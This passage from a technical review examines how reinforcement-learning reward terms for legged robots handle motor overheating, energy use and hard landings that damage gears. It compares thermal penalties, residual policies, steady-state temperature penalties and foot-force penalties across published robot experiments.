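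A separate test in simulation better indicates what produced the stepping. Matsuzawa and colleagues changed individual settings back to their rough-terrain values and trained three policies for each case. With the lower weight on unequal leg torque, the policies still stepped. With the lower weight on abrupt output changes, one policy rolled on its wheels and training failed for the other two. With both weights lowered, all three rolled. The imbalance penalty thus seems to have contributed to the cooler gait, but only in combination with the smoothness penalty. The test recorded foot movements but did not measure torque or heat.

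The formula for unequal leg torque helps explain why the penalty alone was not enough. It compares each joint only with the same joint on the other three legs, so if all four calf motors carry the same large torque, they add nothing to the penalty. The formula also smooths the torques over time before comparing them. If the smoothing updates at every policy step, it covers about 0.8 seconds for the flat-terrain policy. That is longer than a stepping cycle, so a leg that is briefly in the air adds little imbalance. For the rough-terrain policy, the smoothing covers less than a tenth of a second, so lifting a foot increases the penalty more.

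In December, the robot completed the Tsukuba course in all six autonomous runs, using the flat-terrain policy everywhere except on stairs. Each run lasted more than an hour, and the highest motor temperature ranged from 51 to 68 °C. Total squared torque was again higher than under the manufacturer's controller, by about 20%. The air was only 7 to 13 °C, compared with 25 to 27 °C during the October trials, so the outdoor test at 28 °C is better evidence about heating.

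### What energy penalties do achieve

Energy penalties can produce efficient gaits with very little reward design. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) trained a Unitree A1 without prescribing a gait, using a reward for moving at a target speed, a bonus for staying up and a penalty on mechanical power. The robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and bounced at 1.5 m/s, much as horses and sheep change gait with speed.

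In simulation, these policies used about 65% less energy per meter than a conventional model-based controller when walking, 47% less when trotting and 3% less when bouncing. Torque, changes in torque, joint speed and foot slip also fell during training, although the reward had no terms for them. A single energy penalty can therefore partly replace several others. Fu and colleagues did not report motor temperatures, and the fall in overall torque does not show how the load was shared among the motors.

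Saving energy on a real robot is harder, because the usual formulas predict battery power poorly. Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, started from a trained walking policy for the Unitree Go1 and tried to reduce its power use in two ways. One was a penalty on mechanical power plus Joule heating:

Σ max(0, τ × ω + (R / k²) × τ²)

where R and k are motor constants. The other was a penalty on the output of a neural network that they had trained to predict battery current from the motors' torques and speeds, using measurements from the real robot.

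Nai and colleagues allowed 24 policies from each approach to be tested on the robot. Excluding the power the robot uses with its motors idle, the best policy trained with the formula saved 5 to 12%, depending on speed, and the best policy trained with the neural network saved 24 to 28%. Among the policies trained with the formula, those with larger predicted savings generally had smaller measured savings, and many used more power than the original. Nai and colleagues had picked these policies because the formula rated them highly, so the comparison covers a narrow range, but the formula was clearly a poor guide for choosing among them.

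The policy trained with the neural network held its front legs closer to the body and produced lower peak torques at important joints. Both changes would probably help keep the motors cool, but Nai and colleagues measured battery current, not motor temperature.

A policy can lower both energy use and the temperature of the hottest motor. On the real Go2, carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s, the temperature-trained policy of Ségas and colleagues drew 142 W, compared with 244 W for the baseline, even though only the baseline had a penalty on joint power. Subtracting the 44 W that the robot uses when idle leaves about 98 W and 200 W. Much of the saving came from lower Joule heat. On the Go2-W, the hottest motor was also cooler, but total squared torque was higher. A penalty on total Joule heat would therefore favor the Go2's change of gait but discourage the Go2-W's.

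## How can a policy be trained to limit motor temperature?

Since late 2025, researchers have trained policies to limit motor temperature using signals such as how fast a hot motor is heating or the temperature it would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. These signals work better than penalizing the policy when a simulated motor gets too hot, because training favors actions that bring reward within a few seconds, while a motor takes many minutes to heat up.

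### The mismatch in time scales

By a common rule of thumb, which *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) applies to engine control, training with a discount factor of γ takes about 1/(1 − γ) future steps into account. Lin, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, convert this to seconds by multiplying by the time between steps. For a policy that acts 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99:

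effective horizon = 0.02 s / (1 − 0.99) = 2 s

The Go2's hip motor, by comparison, has a time constant of about 30 minutes.

An extra 10 W of heating warms one of the Go2's motors by only about 0.05 °C in two seconds, so over that time a penalty on temperature is almost the same for a gait that will overheat the motor as for one that won't.

Raising the discount factor would lengthen the horizon, but a 30-minute horizon would require a factor of about 0.99999. The policy takes 90,000 actions in that time, and the learning algorithm would have to identify which of them caused the overheating. Longer episodes alone would not help either. When an episode reaches its 20-second limit, the set-up of Rudin and colleagues already adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, discounted by the same factor.

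Before learned policies, engineers limited motor temperature by calculating how much torque a motor could produce without overheating. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe a 2008 method that calculated the largest current a motor could take for a very short burst, such as a jump, and a 2014 method that capped joint torque at a level the motor could hold for 120 seconds. Their own controller predicts the motor's core temperature 30 seconds ahead and adjusts the cap to keep that temperature at or below 80 °C. On a humanoid's moving arm, it allowed muscle tensions of about 350 newtons at first and about 250 once the motors were warm. They warn that such a cap can change the whole body's motion and cause severe problems for walking.

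### Limiting how fast a hot motor may heat

A control barrier function (CBF) condition turns a limit on temperature into a limit on heating. Let T be a motor's temperature and T_max the highest temperature allowed. The motor is safe as long as its margin h is not negative:

h = T_max − T ≥ 0

The CBF condition restricts how fast the margin may shrink:

dh/dt + κh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the margin's rate of change, and κ is a positive constant that sets how cautious the condition is. (The papers below write κ as γ with a subscript, but it has nothing to do with the discount factor.) Because T_max is fixed, the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so the condition becomes:

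dT/dt ≤ κ × (T_max − T)

Suppose the limit is 80 °C and κ is 0.1 per minute. A motor at 40 °C may warm by at most 4 °C per minute, a motor at 70 °C by at most 1 °C per minute, and a motor at 80 °C not at all. Above 80 °C the allowed rate is negative, so the motor has to cool. A motor that starts below the limit and always meets the condition never exceeds it, because the allowed heating rate falls to zero as its temperature approaches the limit.

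To use the condition in training, designers penalize the amount by which each motor breaks it:

penalty = Σ max(0, dT/dt − κ × (T_max − T))

The heating rate depends on the torque at that moment, so the penalty responds to an action immediately. But using a penalty loses the mathematical guarantee, because a policy can still break the condition if doing so earns more reward elsewhere.

### A snowman's neck

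*Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) used this penalty on a walking robot version of Disney's animated snowman. The robot is 89 cm tall and weighs 14.9 kg. Small motors in its slim neck hold up a large head, and its costume makes overheating more likely. The neck motors often overheated in early tests.

To compute temperature in the simulator, Müller and colleagues used a simple model for each neck motor:

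dT/dt = −α × (T − T_surroundings) + β × torque²

The model's three constants were fitted to 20 minutes of recordings, and its average error on a separate 10-minute recording was 1.9 °C. The fitted ambient temperature is 44 °C, which is plausible inside a costume. If α, fitted at 0.038, is a rate per second, the time constant is only about 26 seconds. In that case, a policy can learn to limit temperature more easily in the neck than in a quadruped's legs, although 26 seconds is still long compared with a two-second horizon.

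The policy receives the motor temperatures as inputs. For training, Müller and colleagues set the limit to 80 °C and clipped temperatures to between 70 and 85 °C, so that the policy had to learn about only that narrow range. They chose κ so that a motor at 85 °C could always meet the condition by producing no torque. In the model, a resting motor at 85 °C cools by 0.038 × (85 − 44) ≈ 1.56 degrees per second. The condition requires cooling of 5κ, so κ is 1.56 / 5 ≈ 0.312. With a larger κ, the policy would be penalized at 85 °C whatever action it took.

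Müller and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the thermal penalty by having the robot look upward and slowly turn its head from side to side. Without the penalty, the neck-tilt motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to protect it. The policy trained with the penalty used less torque from early on, with only a slightly larger tracking error. Near 80 °C, it moved the head closer to horizontal, which took extra torque at first but less afterward. After an hour of the same motion, the temperature had leveled off at 77.3 °C, and the joints were off their targets by an average of 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees.

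The baseline's reward penalized squared joint torque, but only weakly. Two newton-meters of torque at a joint subtracted 0.004 points, while a neck joint 0.1 radians off its target subtracted 0.4. This small torque penalty did not protect the neck, but a larger one might have. The reward also included a CBF penalty for joint positions near the end of their range. Müller and colleagues say that their CBF penalties prevented violations in their experiments, but they do not report whether torques stayed within the motors' limits.

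### The same penalty on a quadruped

Qian and colleagues extended the method to all twelve motors of a Unitree A1. They added their thermal network to the simulator, fed the motor temperatures to the policy and set the limit to 60 °C. Since a motor can't warm up much in a 20-second episode, they started many simulated robots with motors already near or above the limit. They also added payloads of up to 4 kg and steady pushes, because without them the motors rarely came close to overheating.

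Carrying a 3 kg payload, the real robot walked for more than 26 minutes under the thermally trained policy, compared with about 7 minutes under the baseline. Under the thermally trained policy, it stopped only when the battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. The motors started the two runs at different temperatures because Qian and colleagues worked outdoors and could not control the conditions.

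The baseline had no torque penalty, so adding a simple one might have achieved part of the gain. Qian and colleagues do not say whether the baseline's torques stayed within the motors' limits.

The two policies were compared in simulation, with a 4 kg load on one side of the body, to find out why the robot ran cooler. The thermally trained policy carried the body higher, pitched it more, and took quicker steps. Its peak and RMS joint torques were much lower, but the feet pushed against the ground about as hard as with the other policy. In the higher, more pitched posture, a given joint torque produces more upward force at the foot.

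The policy kept this cautious posture even when the motors were cool. Qian and colleagues say this limits the robot on steep slopes and stairs, but they trained the policy on nearly flat ground, so some of the limitation may come from the training terrain rather than the thermal penalty.

The temperature clipping may also have contributed. The penalty treats every motor below 55 °C as if it were at 55 °C, so the allowed heating rate is never more than 5κ. Without clipping, the limit for a motor at 25 °C would be 35κ. Cool motors heat fastest, so the penalty may discourage high torque when the robot has the most thermal margin.

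Ségas and colleagues object more generally that a penalty on the heating rate depends on the temperature at which an episode starts as well as on the quality of the gait. For example, at a steady 3 newton-meters, the Go2's hip motor warms by about 0.9 °C per minute if it starts at 25 °C, but not at all once it has leveled off at 54 °C. The same torque could therefore break a limit on heating rate only when the motor is cool.

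### A second network for hot motors

Wan and colleagues, from the same university department as Qian and colleagues, tried to keep the robot agile while its motors were cool. They first trained an ordinary walking policy on slopes, stairs and obstacles, then froze it. A second network, called a residual policy, learned to add corrections to the first one's output:

target angle = default angle + ordinary policy's output + correction

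Only the residual policy receives the motor temperatures. It also receives the frozen policy's internal estimate of the terrain. Its reward has three parts. One is the ordinary walking reward. Another penalizes large corrections, which keeps the robot's motion close to the original gait unless there is a reason to change it. The thermal part multiplies each motor's heating rate by a weight that depends on its temperature:

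thermal reward = −1000 × Σ weight(T) × dT/dt

Wan and colleagues describe the weight as almost zero for cool motors and rising exponentially above about 50 °C. The formula in their paper instead keeps the weight constant up to the 60 °C limit, but it probably contains a misprint. Unlike the CBF penalty, this term also adds reward whenever a motor cools.

They compared three policies in simulation: the ordinary policy, the ordinary policy with corrections, and a single network trained to handle both walking and heat. The simulated robots carried 3 kg at 1 m/s up a 20° slope or over stairs with 10 cm steps. The table shows the outcomes for different starting temperatures:

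| Policy | Motors start at 30 °C | Motors start at 58 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | More than 99% succeed | About 70% overheat |
| Ordinary policy with corrections | Almost the same as the ordinary policy | Fewer than 10% overheat, but about 70% drift off course on stairs and 45% on slopes |
| Single network | Falls or gets stuck on stairs, and often drifts on slopes | Stays below 60 °C on average, with the same problems |

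The robot drifted because, when a motor heated quickly, the corrections let it turn away from its planned heading, which reduced the load. This protects the motor, but a robot on a narrow staircase may not have room to turn.

The single network's failures on stairs are weaker evidence than they look. It first learned to walk on difficult terrain, but Wan and colleagues added the thermal reward only later, when training on nearly flat ground, because adding it on difficult terrain had produced a policy that stood still. The standing policy does suggest that one network struggles to learn both tasks, at least with those reward weights. However, they used the same weights for all the policies, so a smaller thermal weight might have let the single network keep walking.

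In a fairer comparison, thousands of simulated robots walked on flat ground for 800 seconds with motors that started at 20 °C. The single network kept the motors cool, but its speed errors varied widely. With the corrections, the robots followed commands almost as accurately as under the ordinary policy, and most of their motors reached peak temperatures just below the limit.

A real A1 carrying a 3 kg payload attempted a 650 m outdoor route over slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. Under the ordinary policy, a front knee motor overheated after about 5 minutes, before the robot was halfway. Under the single network, the motors warmed slowly, but the robot lost its balance going down the stairs. With the corrections, the robot finished the route in about 13 minutes and could have kept walking, since no motor had reached 50 °C. The corrections grew gradually as the motors warmed and were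 clearly active below 50 °C.

### Penalizing where the temperature is heading

Ségas and colleagues' method does not need the policy to know the motor temperatures at all. It penalizes each motor's predicted steady-state temperature.

A motor's steady-state temperature responds far more strongly to a change of gait than its current temperature does. If the torque in the Go2's hip motor falls from 4.5 to 3 newton-meters, the motor is only about 0.01 °C cooler after one second than it would have been, but its steady-state temperature drops from about 86 to 54 °C. The steady-state temperature therefore gives the learning algorithm a clear signal within a single stride.

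At every training step, the simulator calculates the penalty using running averages of each joint's squared torque and speed over about one second.

The simulator then puts these averages into the Go2's thermal network and assumes that no temperature is changing any more. Each of the network's thirteen heat balances becomes an ordinary linear equation, in which the heat entering a part equals the heat leaving it. Together they form a system that a computer can solve in microseconds:

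A × T = b

T is the list of thirteen steady-state temperatures. The matrix A describes how easily heat flows between the parts and to the air, adjusted for the higher resistance of hot windings. The list b contains the heat sources and the effect of the room temperature, which Ségas and colleagues fixed at 30 °C. Heat capacities don't appear because they affect only how long the motors take to reach these temperatures.

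Next, the simulator rescales each motor's temperature so that 40 °C or less counts as 0 and 80 °C counts as 1:

x = max(0, (T − 40) / 40)

Finally, it combines the twelve values into a soft maximum, which depends mostly on the hottest motors:

soft maximum = ((x₁²⁰ + x₂²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) / 12)^(1/20)

Suppose one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 50 °C. The soft maximum is then about 0.88. If all twelve were heading for 52.5 °C, the average temperature would be the same, but the soft maximum would be 0.31. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty by moving load away from the hottest motor. An ordinary maximum would also reward this, but it would give the learning algorithm information about only one motor at a time.

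In the version they used on the real robot, Ségas and colleagues multiplied the soft maximum by 0.2 and subtracted the result from the reward. They added this penalty after 5,000 rounds of training, when the policy could already handle the terrain.

In the thermal network, faster walking improves cooling. The model's conductance from the thigh and calf motors to the air is about 11% higher at 1.5 m/s than at 1 m/s. If the penalty used the robot's measured speed, a policy could therefore lower the predicted temperatures by walking faster than commanded. Ségas and colleagues instead use the commanded speed, which the policy can't influence.

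### Endurance on the real Go2

Ségas and colleagues compared the resulting policy with their baseline in two tests. In the first, the robot carried 5 kg on flat ground at 1 m/s. In the second, it walked a 239 m factory circuit without a payload, climbing a steep staircase and descending a ramp on every lap.

| Test | Baseline | Thermally trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg on flat ground | Overheats after 19 minutes (1.1 km) | Battery empty after 174 minutes (10.0 km) |
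| Room temperature | 22 °C | 26 °C |
| Factory circuit, no payload | Overheats after 25 laps (111 minutes) | Battery empty after 47 laps (193 minutes) |
| Room temperature | 23 °C | 25 °C |

The thermally trained policy was tested in warmer rooms, which put it at a disadvantage. Its hottest motor still stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature with the payload and 22 °C below it on the circuit.

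Part of the gain came from using less energy. With the payload, the thermally trained policy drew 142 W for 174 minutes, so the battery supplied about 410 watt-hours. At the baseline's 244 W, the same energy would have lasted about 100 minutes if no motor had overheated. On the circuit, the baseline used 13.4 watt-hours per lap and the thermally trained policy used 8.8, so the baseline would have run out of battery after about 31 laps. Most of the 22 extra laps therefore came from saving energy. With the payload, saving energy and avoiding overheating contributed about equally to the gain.

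The robot climbed the same stairs under both policies. In simulation, the new penalty slightly worsened speed tracking on stairs but reduced the robot's final position error by 20% on uphill slopes. With half the penalty weight, performance dropped little on any terrain, but the motors ran hotter. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 increased speed errors on stairs, rough ground and downhill slopes and cooled the motors by only a few more degrees.

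### Leaving temperature out of the reward

Some teams manage heat without including predicted temperatures in the reward. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 that the team entered in running races in Beijing in August 2026. Before they addressed heating, the robot's motors shut down after about 50 m and it fell.

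One team considered motor temperature too hard to simulate for use as a reward or an input. Instead, they penalized squared torque at the joints that had run hottest in practice, the hip joints that swing the legs forward and back. They also added metal plates to carry heat away from the motors, and a program that slows the robot when any motor's drive electronics pass 120 °C. The program stops the robot at 127 °C, just before the firmware would intervene at 130 °C.

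In the 1500 m race, the robot finished seventh of 35, and its temperature peaked at 119 °C, so the program never slowed it. In the 100 m race, it ran faster and crossed the slowdown threshold after 22 seconds, shortly before the finish. The robot no longer shut down from heat in the races Inami and colleagues have logs for, but they did not test the torque penalty, the plates and the pacing separately.

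The stepping gait that Matsuzawa and colleagues developed for their wheeled Go2-W also kept the motors cool without a thermal model, but the robot climbed less well. In simulation, it reliably climbed steps of up to 7 cm, compared with 23 cm for the policy trained on rough terrain. They therefore marked the stairs on the robot's map so that it would switch policies there. Unlike Wan and colleagues' corrections, which depend on motor temperature, this switch depends only on location, so it works only on a route that someone has mapped in advance.

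### Choosing between the approaches

The methods differ mainly in how much an engineer must measure beforehand and in whether the robot can respond to a motor that is already hot.

| Approach | What must be known about the robot | Temperatures used while it runs | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, CBF penalty | A simple thermal model of the neck motors | Neck motors, as policy inputs | Some tracking accuracy near the limit |
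| Qian and colleagues, CBF penalty | A thermal network of the whole robot | All twelve motors, as policy inputs | Agility, even when the motors are cool |
| Wan and colleagues, residual policy | A thermal network of the whole robot | All twelve motors, as inputs to the second network | Accurate steering when the motors are hot |
| Ségas and colleagues, steady-state penalty | A thermal network of the whole robot | None | Some speed accuracy on stairs |
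| Inami and colleagues, torque penalty and speed limiter | Which joints run hottest and when the firmware cuts in | Motor drives, read by a separate program | Speed when the motor drives are hot |
| Matsuzawa and colleagues, stepping gait | What causes the load to build up | None | Climbing ability, so stairs need another policy |

The endurance times do not show which method is best, because the robots, payloads, routes and baselines all differed. Ségas and colleagues argue that their penalty gives a better learning signal than a CBF penalty, but they did not train a CBF policy on the Go2 for comparison.

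Ségas and colleagues' policy also can't distinguish a hot motor from a cold one, so it always uses the same gait to keep the motors cool. This is enough when the gait's steady-state temperatures are safe. They might not be on a hotter day or with a heavier load than in training, and the policy would keep using the same gait until the robot shut down. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a program that adjusts the commanded speed using the thermal model's live predictions. Inami and colleagues' speed limiter works similarly but uses measured temperatures, and it could be combined with any of the training methods.

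## Why do torque and velocity limits miss hard impacts?

A hard landing can overload the gears within a few milliseconds. Limits on joint torque and velocity miss this load because it comes from the ground, not the motor, and because it may be over before the controller takes its next reading.

### The load on the gears

Most legged robots have a gearbox between each motor and its joint. When a foot hits the ground, its speed changes abruptly, and the gears force the rotor, the spinning part of the motor, to change speed too. The rotor's inertia resists this change, and the gear teeth carry the resulting torque.

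The gears make that resistance much larger. As *AthenaZero* explains, a gearbox that slows the motor by a factor of N multiplies the rotor's inertia, as it appears at the joint, by N². Engineers call the result reflected inertia. A ratio of 6 multiplies the rotor's inertia by 36, and a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000. The load on the gears follows from it:

torque from impact = reflected inertia × change in joint speed / time taken

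As an illustration, suppose a joint with a reflected inertia of 0.01 kg·m² loses 10 radians per second in 2 milliseconds:

0.01 × 10 / 0.002 = 50 newton-meters

The 50 newton-meters is an average over the 2 milliseconds, and the motor's own torque adds to or subtracts from it. Robots usually estimate joint torque from motor current, and torque penalties usually use the output of the simulated PD controller. Neither includes the 50 newton-meters. The controller reacts to the change in speed, but with the damping gain of 1 that Wan and colleagues used, its torque changes by only 10 newton-meters. Clipping the motor's torque has no effect on the rest.

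A velocity limit doesn't help either, because it doesn't restrict how abruptly a joint stops. The 10 radians per second in the example is below the 12 that ANYmal's joints can reach. A penalty on joint acceleration better reflects the abrupt stop, but the measured acceleration depends on the time step. The joint decelerates at 5,000 rad/s² over 2 milliseconds, but at only 500 rad/s² when averaged over the 20 milliseconds between two actions of a 50 Hz policy. If the torque pulse comes at a random moment, readings taken every 20 milliseconds miss it nine times out of ten.

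### What happens in a simple leg

*Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah* (Wensing, Wang and colleagues, 2017) analyzes landings with a model of one leg. A 32 kg body sits on a 3 kg leg, which a motor can push up and down through a gear with a 0.1 m radius. A stiff spring represents the rubber foot pad and any give in the ground. These values are roughly those of the Cheetah, a running quadruped.

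The body and leg fall together at 1 m/s with the motor producing no torque. When the foot stops, the body keeps moving down, so the joint has to start turning and the gears jerk the rotor into motion. This makes the leg harder to stop than its own mass would suggest. The effective mass at the foot is:

effective mass = leg mass + body mass × I / (body mass × r² + I)

where I is the reflected inertia and r is the radius of the gear wheel. With no reflected inertia, the ground has to stop only the leg. With a very large one, the joint is as good as locked, and the ground has to stop the whole robot. The peak force is approximately:

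peak force = landing speed × √(contact stiffness × effective mass)

For the Cheetah's reflected inertia of 0.01 kg·m², the effective mass is about 4 kg and the peak force about 2,000 newtons, almost six times the weight of the body and leg. The force peaks about 3 milliseconds after touchdown and is over after 6. The same equations give the torque on the gears. The table shows how both loads change with the gear ratio, if all the reflected inertia comes from the rotor and nothing else changes:

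| Gear ratio | Reflected inertia (kg·m²) | Peak ground force (newtons) | Peak torque on the gears (newton-meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.0025 | 1,800 | 14 |
| As modeled | 0.01 | 2,000 | 49 |
| Double | 0.04 | 2,600 | 139 |

The motor's own torque is zero in every row, so a torque limit would not detect these impacts. Ground force also only partly reflects the load on the gears. Doubling the gear ratio raises the ground force by less than 30% but almost triples the torque on the gears.

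Wensing and colleagues gave the real Cheetah a low gear ratio of 5.8 for this reason. With less gearing, the motor has to produce more torque itself, so it heats up more. A spring between the gearbox and the leg also softens the impact, but it makes the foot force harder to control. The leg's mechanical bandwidth limits how quickly the motor can adjust that force. Wensing and colleagues calculate that a spring like the one in StarlETH, another quadruped, would lower this bandwidth from about 80 Hz to 13.5 Hz.

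The same landing speed can therefore be harmless for one robot and damaging for another. *Design and Analysis of a Nonlinear Parallel Mechanism Coupling* (2026) compares the reflected mass at the foot, averaged over all directions, for several humanoid legs. This mass is 0.3 to 0.4 kg for a new design and 0.6 to 0.8 kg for the MIT Humanoid, even though the MIT leg is lighter. By the formula above, the MIT leg would hit the ground with roughly 40% more force at the same speed.

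### Broken knee gears in robot soccer

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) describe the clearest reported case of impact damage in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained humanoids 51 cm tall and weighing 3.5 kg to play one-on-one soccer. Fast gaits and hard kicks often broke gears in the robots' knees, and the team attributed this damage to the feet hitting the ground and the ball.

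The simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 newton-meters. The fitted reflected inertia was 0.045 kg·m², which is 4.5 times the value in the Cheetah model, even though the robot weighs about a tenth as much. At that inertia, a knee that changes speed by 1 radian per second in 9 milliseconds puts 5 newton-meters on its gears, which is more than the motor's maximum torque.

Haarnoja and colleagues penalized the time integral of knee torque peaks above 5 newton-meters. They took the torque from the MuJoCo simulator's constraint forces, which keep bodies from passing through each other and enforce other physical limits. The simulated motors could not reach 5 newton-meters, so a penalty on motor torque above that threshold would always have been zero.

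An integral also includes torque peaks between the policy's actions, which were 25 milliseconds apart, if the simulator adds up the torque at every physics step. But it can give very different impacts the same penalty. If only the excess above 5 newton-meters counts, 50 newton-meters for 2 milliseconds is penalized as much as 14 newton-meters for 10 milliseconds, although the first is more likely to break a tooth. The exact formula is uncertain, because the paper's list of rewards describes the penalty as the size of the knee torque and mentions no threshold.

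Haarnoja and colleagues report that the resulting policies "rarely broke knee gears", but they give no count of breakages before or after the change, and they did not train a policy without the knee penalty for comparison. They also rewarded an upright posture to prevent falls, which may also have reduced breakages, because the forward lean it discouraged had made the gait faster and more dynamic. The real pitch also had rubber tiles, which soften impacts.

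The robots still walked at 0.57 m/s, compared with 0.20 m/s for the manufacturer's scripted gait, but their hip joints kept working loose.

This case shows that capping motor torque does not protect the gears. The final reward has no other torque penalty and no joint-velocity penalty, and the paper does not describe the rewards of the policies that broke the gears, so the case does not show a policy that obeyed a penalized limit.

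### Penalizing force or foot motion

Other researchers have penalized the force on the foot or the motion that produces it.

Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2021) used a force threshold to train a small quadruped, Solo8, to hop and bound in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization*. Whenever the total force on the four feet exceeds the threshold, the reward drops by an amount proportional to that force. The policy can stand and push off normally without a penalty, but impacts below the threshold aren't penalized either, so this penalty does not train the policy to soften them.

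Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QuietWalk*, instead penalized the squared vertical force on each foot of a Unitree G1 humanoid:

penalty = α × (left foot force² + right foot force²)

Squaring the force on each foot penalizes hard landings heavily, and any reduction in force lowers the penalty. But the penalty also applies to ordinary walking. A robot that weighs 300 newtons adds 90,000 to the sum when it stands on one foot and 45,000 when it stands evenly on two. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty by keeping both feet on the ground for longer, without landing more softly. The squared foot-force penalty of Dowdy and Chagas Vaz has the same property, and they did not measure whether it reduced damage.

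Penalties on foot motion can be computed without contact forces. For the snowman robot Olaf, Müller and colleagues penalized the squared change in each foot's vertical velocity from one simulation step to the next, up to a cap. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) penalized the squared speed of the feet at contact on Sony's robot dog aibo, along with joint acceleration and abrupt changes in the body's rotation. They also let the policy adjust the gains of its PD controller, and it learned to loosen the joints just before touchdown.

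Strong impact penalties, like heavy torque penalties, can teach a robot to stand still. Watanabe and colleagues therefore multiplied the foot-velocity penalty by five only after the robot could follow speed commands. When they applied the full penalties from the start, the robot never learned to walk. Hu and colleagues also increased their penalty gradually.

### Quieter steps and softer landings

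Three of the four projects aimed mainly at quieter walking and measured sound on the real robot, but none of the four measured the load on the gears.

| Work | Sound on the real robot | Evidence about impact |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 13.5 dB lower on average over a 5-minute run | Lower peak foot speed at impact |
| Hu and colleagues | 7.2 dB lower on average and 5.0 dB lower at the peak | No comparison of forces between policies |
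| Watanabe and colleagues | Quietest of four controllers | Average foot contact speed in simulation fell from 0.417 to 0.123 m/s |
| Bogdanovic and colleagues | Not measured | Low contact forces, estimated from joint torques |

A drop of 13.5 dB means the sound pressure fell to about a fifth. The penalties on torque, joint acceleration and joint limits in Olaf's baseline reward had not made its steps quiet. Müller and colleagues conclude that their new penalty reduces impact forces, which is plausible given the lower foot speed. They also expect less wear and a longer operating life, but did not test either.

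Watanabe and colleagues' baseline used rewards based on those of Rudin and colleagues. If the aibo's effective mass and the floor stayed the same, the formula for peak force suggests the slower contact would reduce the force by about 70%. This is a rough estimate because the recorded speed is an average over ten seconds of simulated walking, and the policy also changed joint stiffness.

Hu and colleagues tested the barefoot G1 at an average of 1.2 m/s on concrete, carpet, wood and a yoga mat. The new penalty made the robot quieter than their ordinary learned policy did, but it reduced the peak sound level less than the average, and the peak is probably more relevant to gear damage. Unitree's own controller was quieter still, by 4.2 dB on average and 2.3 dB at the peak. Hu and colleagues used force readings from sensor insoles to train and test a force predictor, not to compare the policies.

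Bogdanovic and colleagues dropped Solo8 from heights of up to 1 m, and the estimated contact force barely exceeded that of its regular 50 cm hops. However, they calculated the force from the torques that the motors applied, which leaves out the rotor's resistance, the same load that current-based torque readings miss. The foot may have landed as softly as the estimate suggests, but the test can't confirm it. Policies from an earlier training stage without the force penalty did hit the ground hard on the real robot, but the later stage also added uneven ground, a new task reward and a penalty on abrupt torque changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the force penalty.

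The comparisons show that a gait trained with ordinary penalties can still have hard or noisy landings, but none of the four papers reports whether the motors stayed within their torque and velocity limits in these tests.

A policy can also become quieter by walking more slowly than commanded. *Minimizing Acoustic Noise* (2025), which presents a method for quadrupeds, therefore sets out to compare noise at both the same commanded speed and the same actual speed. Watanabe and colleagues also compared their controllers at measured speeds.

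Softer steps can make a robot less able to handle rough ground. The aibo's baseline policy climbed a 7-degree slope, the steepest of any controller in the test, while the quietest policy was the least robust. When Watanabe and colleagues trained with bumps of up to 3 cm instead of 1 cm, the robot climbed about as well as the baseline and was still the third-quietest. A policy can also be adjustable. According to Hu and colleagues, QuietPaw, a 2025 method for quadrupeds, constrains noise and can adjust how quiet the robot is to suit its surroundings.

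### Can simulated contact forces be trusted?

Simulated contact forces are good enough for training a policy to land more gently, but they are poor predictors of whether a gear will break.

One problem is that the simulated force of an impact can depend on the time step. If a simulator treats the ground as rigid and stops the foot within a single step, the average force over that step is the foot's change in momentum divided by the length of the step. Rudin and colleagues used steps of 5 milliseconds, while Hu and colleagues used 2, as did Dowdy and Chagas Vaz. In the illustrative joint from earlier, the same loss of speed would put 20 newton-meters on the gears with a 5-millisecond step and 50 with a 2-millisecond step. Simulators that model a softer contact can spread the force over several steps, but the peak then depends on the chosen stiffness. In Wensing and colleagues' model, making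 the contact four times as stiff doubles the peak force.

Müller and colleagues had to cap their velocity penalty because the physics engine can produce very large velocity changes when it resolves a contact. Without the cap, such a jump could dominate the reward and destabilize the network that estimates future rewards during training. But once a landing exceeds the cap, a harder impact adds no further penalty, so the policy has little incentive to make the worst landings slightly softer.

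Policies can also exploit errors in the contact model. Bogdanovic and colleagues found that without their force penalty, a policy could learn to hit the ground hard, which worked well in simulation but poorly on the real robot. The penalty helped even though the simulated forces were inaccurate, because it kept the policy away from the hard contacts that were simulated poorly.

The simulator must also include reflected inertia, or the simulated leg will be easier to stop than the real one. *Impact-Invariant Control* (2023) describes a running controller for the two-legged robot Cassie. Settings tuned in simulation worked on the real robot only after careful modeling of reflected inertia and how the motors' available torque falls with speed.

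Hu and colleagues based their penalty on forces predicted by a neural network instead of the simulator's contact forces. They trained the network on insole readings from the real robot to predict the vertical force on each foot from 0.12 seconds of joint positions, speeds and accelerations. Its typical error on new recordings was about 14 newtons per foot. When they removed the part of the training that enforced the robot's equations of motion, the error rose to 106 newtons for the left foot and 79 for the right.

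But the insoles recorded only 50 readings a second. An impact of about 6 milliseconds, like the one in the Cheetah model, would fall entirely between two readings more than two-thirds of the time. The small error therefore shows that the network predicts slower changes in force well, but not that it captures the sharpest peaks.

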